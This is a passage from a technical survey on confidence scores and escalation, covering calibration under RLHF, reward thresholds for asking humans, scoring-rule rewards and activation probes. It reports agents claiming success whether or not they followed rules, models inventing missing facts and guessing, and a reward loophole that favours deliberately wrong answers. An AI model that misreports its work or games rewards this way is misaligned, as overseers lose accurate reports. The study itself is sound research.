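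Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harmful to calibration, but in this setting it lowered ECE on four of the six datasets. Accuracy rose by more than ECE fell in all four, so the model probably did become slightly more confident. The main damage is in the third row, where accuracy plus ECE, again a rough guide to average confidence, is 99.7% on CommonsenseQA and almost exactly 100% on SciQ. The confidence score barely varied and its AUROC was near 0.5, so no threshold could usefully separate right answers from wrong ones. The harm came more from letting a biased reward model grade confidence than from preference training itself.

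Both fixes lower ECE substantially. On grade-school math, PPO-M cut it by 6.4 points while accuracy rose by 2.7 points, and the models' scores on general conversation tests stayed about the same. However, the fixes hardly improved how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, neither fix beats the AUROC of the model before RLHF, so although average confidence would be closer to actual accuracy, an operator would have no better idea of which answers to check.

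The PPO-C formula suggests one reason. Its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a response even slightly better than average gets the highest reward at a confidence of 1, and one slightly worse gets it at 0. The formula doesn't reward a model for stating 70% when it is right 70% of the time. PPO-M likewise only trains the reward model to favor high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. Both methods also use preference as a proxy for correctness.

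A version for DPO did better. It adds PPO-M's two comparisons to the DPO loss, using the model's own implicit rewards. On grade-school math with reasoning, it lowered a Mistral-7B model's ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data gave an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.595, so the added terms account for most of the gain. This is the best evidence here that preference training can teach a model to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

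Stated confidence was better regarded in 2023, largely because Tian and colleagues tested five chat models trained with RLHF and found that it was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Most of the providers hid those probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten samples. The comparison is therefore between stated confidence and sampling agreement. The table gives results on SciQ, a set of science questions, for a prompt that asks for four guesses with a probability for each. "Area" means the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, where higher is better.

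| Model | ECE: agreement | ECE: stated | Area: agreement | Area: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

With stated confidence, ECE improves for every model, but the area improves for only one. On the other two datasets, the area improves for more models, three of the five on trivia and four on TruthfulQA. The area also depends on accuracy, and the most common of ten answers may be right more often than a single response, so the table may understate how well stated confidence ranks answers.

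Tian and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to confidence measured by agreement among samples, but GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell only to 0.165. A likely reason is that ten matching samples count as 100% confidence, which temperature scaling can't change.

Evidence on newer models is less encouraging, though none of it isolates preference training. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a text by its author's age. In five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. Average confidence also differed greatly and reliably between models, so a gate that applied one threshold to all six would in effect decide whether to escalate based on which model answered. The task is narrow and odd, and models may have no useful estimate of their own accuracy on it. On more ordinary questions, Yoon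 and colleagues found that reasoning at length makes stated confidence more accurate, so the reasoning stage may now affect this signal more than the preference stage.

### Which signal survives best

Token probabilities are the best-supported signal for escalation when the answer is short, the provider shows the probabilities and the operator has labeled cases for setting a new threshold. Liu compared signals on one model and found that token entropy was at least as good as the sampling methods, with a fraction of the computation, and much better than asking the model whether its answer was true. Asking the model had an AUROC of 0.427 on TruthfulQA, which is worse than chance, because the model answered "True" for about 90% of its answers and only 42% of them were right. Fitting a logistic curve from token entropy to accuracy cut token entropy's ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, so most of its miscalibration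 could be corrected.

The advantage is modest and depends on the task. On grade-school math, keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest token entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Keeping the shortest half raised it to 96.0%, so a gate based on answer length alone would have done better. Token probabilities are also much less useful when the gate uses only the probability of the final answer token after a long chain of reasoning, as in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues.

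In that situation, sampling agreement is the natural replacement if the model still gives varied answers to questions it gets wrong. Tulu-3 might still do so and Qwen3-14B might not, although both went through preference training. Stated confidence is the most easily distorted of the three signals because the reward acts on it directly. It is worth using when no other signal is available, or when the developer has trained it to match correctness and an AUROC on the operator's own cases shows that the training worked.

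## How training shapes an agent's own decision to ask

The gates described so far compare a score with a threshold that the operator sets. Without such a gate, asking is one of the actions the agent can choose, and training determines how readily the agent chooses it. The agent may ask too rarely or too often even if it knows its own chance of success exactly.

### The threshold that a reward implies

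Suppose training gives an agent a reward of 1 for success, −k for failure and e for asking. If its chance of success is p, acting earns on average

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

An agent that maximizes its reward asks when this is less than e, which means when

p < (e + k)/(1 + k)

The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − e)/(1 + k), so it matches the operator's cost-optimal threshold, 1 − c_l/c_w, only if (1 − e)/(1 + k) = c_l/c_w. The table applies four rewards to the 1,000-case example, where an error costs ten times as much as a question and the optimal threshold is therefore 0.90. The agent knows the true chances throughout.

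| Reward for success, failure, asking | Implied threshold | Cases it asks about | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| 1, −3, 0 | 0.75 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.90 | 400 | 700 |
| 1, 0, 0.97 | 0.97 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

So the choice of reward can produce either kind of error even when the agent is perfectly calibrated. An agent that maximizes the usual RLVR reward, shown in the top row, never asks.

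Designers can set a reward for asking without meaning to. If the task continues after a question, and the human's answer leads to success 97% of the time, then a reward of 1 for final success gives asking an average reward of 0.97. The agent learns to ask whenever it is less than 97% sure. Subtracting 0.07 from the reward for each question would lower that threshold to 90%.

Even a well-chosen reward may have little effect if the agent hardly ever asks, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the agent tries. If a model asks in 1% of its attempts and training samples eight attempts per task, 92% of the groups contain no question, so the value of e makes no difference in those groups.

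Regularizers can move the threshold too. Call the implied threshold τ. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of asking by exp((1 + k)(τ − p)/β). If the reference model acts 99 times for every time it asks, the trained agent asks more often than not only when

p < τ − β·ln(99)/(1 + k)

At β = 0.1, a reward with k = 0 and e = 0.9 has an effective threshold of 0.44 instead of 0.90. A reward with k = 9 and e = 0 also implies a threshold of 0.90, but its effective threshold is 0.85 because the rewards are ten times further apart, so the KL penalty has less effect. (GRPO would treat these two rewards alike, since it rescales them.) A KL penalty that preserves a calibrated token probability can therefore also preserve an agent's tendency not to ask.

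An entropy bonus makes the choice more random. If the agent chooses only between acting and asking, with k = 0 and α = 0.1, it asks 73% of the time when p is 0.10 below the threshold and 27% of the time when p is 0.10 above it. All these formulas describe the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models, like exams with no penalty for wrong answers, have k = 0 and e = 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score that answer below a passable response that contains made-up facts. Letting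 the model search for information does not change the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than declining when the search fails.

Their remedy is to write a confidence target t into each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Setting k to this value and e to 0 gives an implied threshold of exactly t. The deduction is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper lists 2 points for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

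Stating the confidence target matters as well as deducting points for errors. If the penalty is hidden, a model suited to a target of 0.5 will guess too often for a target of 0.9, and no imperfect model can be best at both. One model can adjust to each target if the question states it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and an evaluator can test it by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at several targets. An operator would presumably also want an agent to ask more often when told that errors are serious.

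Kalai and colleagues' proof is about test scores. They argue, but do not test experimentally, that models learn to guess because developers optimize them for the leading benchmarks. This seems likely, especially where the training reward is itself a right-or-wrong check, but their argument does not show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from this optimization.

### Telling overconfidence from readiness to act

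An agent that rarely asks may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may know its chances and have a low threshold for acting alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed their experiments to distinguish these two explanations. They had eight language models predict four kinds of binary decision that people had already made: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, saw it again in a second turn, and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

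In the main experiment, each case included a sentence about how predictable it was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, so the model didn't have to rely on its own estimate of accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fitted a straight line to the escalation rate at each accuracy. They call the accuracy where this line crosses 50% the implicit threshold. The right-hand column of the table gives the ratio of error cost to question cost at which that threshold would be correct.

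| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A low implicit threshold means the model acts readily, although the paper's introduction describes this the other way round. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size does not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than GPT-5-nano. Replacing one GPT-5 model with the other would change the threshold by 38 points, even if no settings changed.

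To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence about accuracy and measured the escalation rate again. If a model escalated as often without the sentence as it had when the sentence gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as its self-estimate. Self-estimates exceeded actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

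Mixtral was the most overconfident model and one of the two most inclined to escalate. Someone who saw only its escalation rate might have thought its confidence was low. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Raising or lowering all its self-estimates by the same amount would make them less accurate on one of these tasks.

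The self-estimates are less certain than the thresholds because they depend on a model applying the same threshold whether or not it is shown an accuracy figure. Several escalation curves also went up and down instead of falling steadily, so a straight line is only a rough summary. Something besides accuracy seems to affect the decision to escalate. On a fifth set of cases, moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

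DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to move the threshold. They told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold for acting, and counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
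| Plus more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen. Its predictions improved, but it escalated less and so acted in cases where it should have asked. The cost ratio helped only when Qwen could reason about what the ratio implied.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of asking. Afterward, the model made the right choice at least 98% of the time with every wording of the costs and on every dataset, including the film task, which was not in its training data.

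However, the fine-tuned model had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. Without the accuracy sentence, it made up figures, usually between 75% and 85%, that were too optimistic on the whole. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time, because at extreme cost ratios the exact accuracy hardly matters. At a ratio of four, where accuracy does matter, the model chose correctly between 48% and 68% of the time. A deployed agent rarely gets a reliable accuracy figure with each case, so besides learning the threshold, it needs to be able to estimate its own accuracy.

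### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Self-estimates are harder in long tasks, where success depends on many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult software tasks to coding agents built on three models that were at the frontier early that year. A separate copy of the same model forecast the chance of success. Before the work, it saw only the task and the code. During the work, it also saw the steps so far, and afterward it saw the finished change. The copy could read files but not run the tests. Each cell gives the average forecast, then the AUROC.

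| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three quarters through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
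| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Nearly every forecast is far too high, and almost none separates successes from failures well. The AUROC figures are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, so the 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. Forecasts made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews for all three models, even though the reviewer has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task, the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the model saw the finished code, but the code failed.

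Forecasts fell during the work, but by about the same amount in tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Whether an agent asks for help can therefore depend on when it makes the forecast. Going by the averages, a Claude agent that asks whenever its forecast is below 50% would carry on after a quarter of the work, ask at the halfway point and at three quarters, and then submit the result without asking.

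Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered them equally for good and bad changes, so it didn't help tell the two apart. Fitting a correction curve to the ordinary reviews corrected the overall level better, cutting their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the corrected forecasts distinguish good changes from bad so poorly that most must stay near the average success rate of 35%, and an agent with a threshold of 0.90 would send almost every task to a human. For the other two models, the forecasts fell more on bad changes than on good ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

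A second opinion from another model would not have helped much either. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Business software may be harder still, because fewer mistakes produce an error message. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle orders, stock and staff requests for a fictional company. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules. In one task, an agent that had to buy only from American vendors picked them by looking for words such as "American" in their names instead of checking their addresses. The code ran without errors, so nothing prompted the agent to ask.

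Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Coding agents learn from tests that pass and scripts that run, and may come to treat working code as a finished task. This explanation fits the reward argument, but the case study did not train any models, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

### How often leading models guess in late 2026

Newer models differ at least as much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* independently tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. Around the end of October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. In mid-November, it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the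 #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the notation above, k = 1 and e = 0, so the threshold is 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score was 46. These figures imply that Fable was wrong on about 22% of the questions and Carbon on about 5%, and that Fable's hallucination rate was around 69%, higher than either GPT-6.2 model's.

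For an operator who pays $10 for each error and $1 each time a human is asked, a thousand of these questions would cost about $2,300 with Fable 5.1 and about $820 with Carbon, if every response that is neither right nor wrong goes to a human. Sending all of them to a human would cost $1,000. Fable 5.1 is the more accurate model, but it is the worse choice here because it guesses much more often.

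The hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of judgment, though. A model that is 60% sure of every answer, and right 60% of the time, should answer everything at a confidence threshold of 0.5, but doing so would give it a hallucination rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate in a September version of the results, 1%, belonged to a model with about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, or by declining nearly every question, including those it could answer correctly.

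The rate can also change quickly within one model family. It fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A drop this large suggests that developers have considerable control over how often a model guesses, but the scores do not show what changed in training.

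### Which part of training is responsible

Comparisons of finished models show that readiness to ask varies widely, but they don't show which regularizer, if any, causes the variation, because the models may differ in several ways at once. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, or Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, may have different data, rewards, regularizers and instructions.

Comparing one model at successive stages of training comes closer to identifying a cause. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a dog's owner gives a prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, without giving the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains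 by admitting that it does not know, pointing out the problem or asking for the missing detail.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tulu-3 after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly made the model decline to answer more often, and RLVR, the last stage, made it decline less often. The pattern was similar in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The exception was questions with missing facts, on which performance fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers think the fine-tuning data may have contained too few such questions.

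The drop after RLVR is the expected result of a reward with k = 0 and e = 0, but this evidence is only suggestive because that stage also changed the training data to math problems and instructions that a program can check. Nobody repeated the stage with a reward for declining or with a different KL penalty. The automatic judge that decided whether a response held back agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between stages are weak evidence. Liu found little loss of variety in Tulu-3's answers, so a model may become less willing to decline without its samples agreeing more.

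Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. This happened even on math and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. However, both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, so a reward for right answers can have affected them only indirectly, as with the lost abstentions that Zeng and colleagues counted.

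Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not make it abstain more often, and on one set of unanswerable math problems it abstained less. Its reasoning often included doubts, but it then gave a definite answer. Sometimes it made up the missing fact and continued. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems but fail to decline them.

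This helps reconcile the results with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate. A model may estimate its chance of being right more accurately and still answer, because even a near-zero chance is enough when the threshold for answering is zero. Instructions can raise the threshold somewhat. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when the model should not answer, both kinds of model abstained more often, with few extra needless refusals.

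To isolate the effect of a regularizer, researchers would need to train one model several times, changing only the KL penalty, the entropy bonus or the amount of label smoothing, and count how often each version asks. None of the studies above does this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measure escalation before and after fine-tuning, but they teach the escalation rule directly, so their results can't show whether a regularizer changes escalation as a side effect. Their method of telling the model its accuracy would be useful in such an experiment, because it can show whether a regularizer changed the model's estimate of its own accuracy or its threshold for asking. If the formula for the KL penalty is roughly right, a stronger penalty should keep the model asking about as often as its reference model did, even when the reward for asking goes up.

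## Restoring a usable signal: scoring-rule rewards, separate estimators and new thresholds

A developer who controls training can change the reward so that it favors accurate confidence. A developer without that control can estimate confidence with a separate tool, or keep the existing score and refit it together with the threshold. Refitting corrects scores that are too high or too low but leaves the cases in nearly the same order, so a signal that ranks cases badly needs a new reward or a separate estimator.

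### Rewarding accurate confidence

The simplest suitable reward uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right-hand side doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the chance of being right is 0.6, the average loss is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.40 for reporting 1.

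Squaring the distance is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, a model that is right 60% of the time would lose an average of 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1, so it would do best to claim certainty. The linear adjustment that Leng and colleagues made to preference rewards has the same flaw.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the usual reward for right answers. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence, and its reward is

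1[right] − (q − 1[right])²

where 1[right] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. One might worry that the model will give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and escape the calibration charge. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

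The proof depends on the weight given to correctness. If that weight is halved, the expected reward becomes p² − 0.5p. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.04, while a deliberately wrong one gets zero. The logarithmic score can favor deliberate errors at any weight because its penalty has no upper limit. At equal weights, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

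RLCR doesn't train a model to decline, because a guess with a 5% chance of being correct still earns a small positive expected reward (0.0025). But the model reports an accurate confidence of 5% with the guess, so an external gate can escalate it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. They tested the trained model on six other datasets.

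| Training and signal | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
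| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary RLVR, stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. RLCR made it informative but lowered accuracy by about one point. Damani and colleagues describe the answer token probability as a poor baseline. Its values were poorly calibrated, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with the highest AUROC on HotpotQA. An operator with enough labeled cases similar to HotpotQA could recalibrate it and do about as well as RLCR without retraining the model.

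RLCR's advantage is clearer on the six other tests, where no other signal scores above 0.60. But its ECE there is still large, at 0.21, so a threshold chosen on HotpotQA would be unsafe on new material.

On math problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples in which another model analyzed the uncertainty of a solution. This version was the best calibrated but lost a good deal of accuracy on unrelated tests, perhaps because the fine-tuning overwrote some of its earlier training.

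### Whether the calibration reward costs accuracy

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* disputes that the two rewards work well together. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% after RLCR and 40.0% after GRPO. RLCR also scored lower on all three code benchmarks, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

The loss isn't uniform. When the GRPO model also had to state its confidence, RLCR beat it on the three easier math benchmarks and lost only on AIME24 and AIME25. The reward itself suggests an explanation. A right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. If the model honestly reports 10% on a hard question, being right is worth only 0.2 more than being wrong. A wrong answer stated at 50% instead of 10% loses 0.24, so on hard questions the reward can depend as much on the confidence as on the answer. (GRPO rescales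 the rewards in each group, which offsets this if all the responses state similar confidence.)

Ma and colleagues propose an alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which splits each response at a marker. The reasoning and answer before the marker get the usual right-or-wrong reward, and the confidence after it gets a separate reward. Each reward updates only the tokens on its side of the marker. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks, using stated confidence throughout.

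| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matches the accuracy of GRPO, which reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. DCPO's ECE was 0.128, far below the untrained model's 0.435 but only slightly below RLCR's 0.139. Its main gain over RLCR is therefore in accuracy, and probably in ranking as well. Its AUROC was 0.914 on AIME24 and 0.951 on AIME25, compared with 0.823 and 0.621 for RLCR, though these tests are small.

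DCPO's confidence reward can reward overconfidence. Each response's target blends the share of the group that was right with whether that response was right. If six of eight responses are right and the two parts are weighted equally, the target is 0.875 for the right responses and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The reward penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, so a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones does best by stating 0.875, when the true chance is 0.75. Squaring the difference would make 0.75 the best report. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to accurate confidence, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and the absolute difference is not one. The method still worked well in their tests, which all used one model.

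### Changing what the model learns to match

The probability of the final answer token needs a different fix, because after written reasoning it is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Yaldiz and colleagues exempt this token from the GRPO reward and train it with cross-entropy instead. The target gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 if it is right, and spreads the probability evenly over all K options if it is wrong. Pushing the chosen answer's probability below 1/K could make the final decision contradict the reasoning.

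If the chance of being right is p, the target for the chosen option averages

p + (1 − p)/K

With two options, a decision with a 60% chance of being right gets a score of 0.80. The score is too high by design, but it rises with the chance of being right, so an operator can convert a threshold of 0.90 on that chance into a threshold of 0.95 on the score.

On content moderation, this lowered the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model from 10.7 to 7.1 points and left accuracy at about 88.5%. The formula predicts an average excess of nearly 6 points at that accuracy, so most of the remaining error may come from the target itself, in which case the conversion would remove it. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 24.4 to 16.0 points for the smallest model. Accuracy fell most for the middle model on the same task, by 2.7 points. Supervised fine-tuning still gave a lower ECE on both training tasks at every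 size. The comparison covers ECE but not ranking.

A model can also learn to predict how much its own answers vary. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and computed an entropy that is higher when the answers differ more in meaning. They fitted a logistic curve to convert this entropy into a probability of being wrong, then used GRPO to train the model to state a number close to that probability. The trained model needs only one extra response to give an estimate based on sampling agreement. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which the developer can switch on after the model has answered, so the answers stay the same.

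The table compares this with a reward based on the Brier score alone. Neither method trained on the math problems.

| Reward | Trivia and search questions: ECE | AUROC | Grade-school math: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Brier score | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Calibrated entropy | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

Confidence trained with either reward ranks answers about equally well, so the difference is in how high the confidence is. The comparison may be unfair to the Brier score. In this setup the answer is fixed before the model states its confidence, so every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation then makes a proper scoring rule push the model toward overconfidence. The division does little harm to the entropy target, which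 doesn't depend on the outcome. A Brier reward without the division would be a better comparison.

The entropy target also fails to separate knowledge from a misconception that the model repeats in every sample. If later training makes the samples more alike, the developer has to recompute the targets.

These experiments all score one answer at a time. A tool-using agent could state its chance of success before each action, and each forecast could be scored with the Brier rule once the task ends. The best forecast at each step would then be the true chance of success given what the agent had seen so far. This would be harder than scoring answers, because a long task yields one outcome for many forecasts and the agent's own actions affect that outcome. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a model to weigh costs, the method worked reliably only if the prompt stated the model's accuracy.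 The agent's forecasts would supply that missing information.

### Estimating confidence from internal activations

A separate estimator predicts success from information about the model's run, without changing the model's output. Its accuracy depends heavily on which information it uses. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's internal activations) had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere. A small network that Ma and colleagues trained on token statistics averaged 0.575 on math.

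*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) had more success with coding agents. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla recorded the activations in the model's final layer at the end of each action, such as a shell command or a database query. They averaged these over the whole attempt, reduced the average to 64 numbers, and fitted a logistic model to predict success from them. The table compares its AUROC with those of two estimators that use only token probabilities. One uses their average, and the other uses 48 features of how they change during the attempt.

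| Model and task | Success rate | Average token probability | 48 features | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
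| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.784 |

The action probe beats both in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, the best score, 0.727, came from another method by Mammen and colleagues, which measures how the activations change from step to step. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. These scores are much better than those of the forecasts Kaddour and colleagues obtained by asking coding agents, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

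The models here are small by the standards of late 2026, and no attempt lasted more than ten turns. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of task, so the results don't show whether a probe works on unfamiliar kinds of task. They suggest using the probe to stop an agent before a bad action takes effect, but it averages over a finished attempt, so that use would require testing it on attempts still in progress. An operator also needs access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't usually offer, and has to refit the probe whenever the model changes.

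Scores for work in progress look considerably weaker. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen and hand difficult tasks to a stronger model instead of a human. They stored a small agent's activations from past successes and failures, then scored each new state by how much closer it was to the failures than to the successes. The AUROC fell from 0.749 before the task began to 0.609 during it for one agent, and from 0.600 to 0.575 for another.

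Even a weak signal can be useful. With a small agent that succeeded on 37% of tasks alone, the full system handed over 64% of tasks to a stronger agent and succeeded on 73.7%. Handing over the same share at random gave 61.7%. About half of this 12-point gain came from having the small agent monitor the stronger one after the handover. Without that monitoring, the system succeeded on 67.9% of tasks, so choosing which tasks to hand over, and when, added about 6 points.

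### New thresholds for the final model

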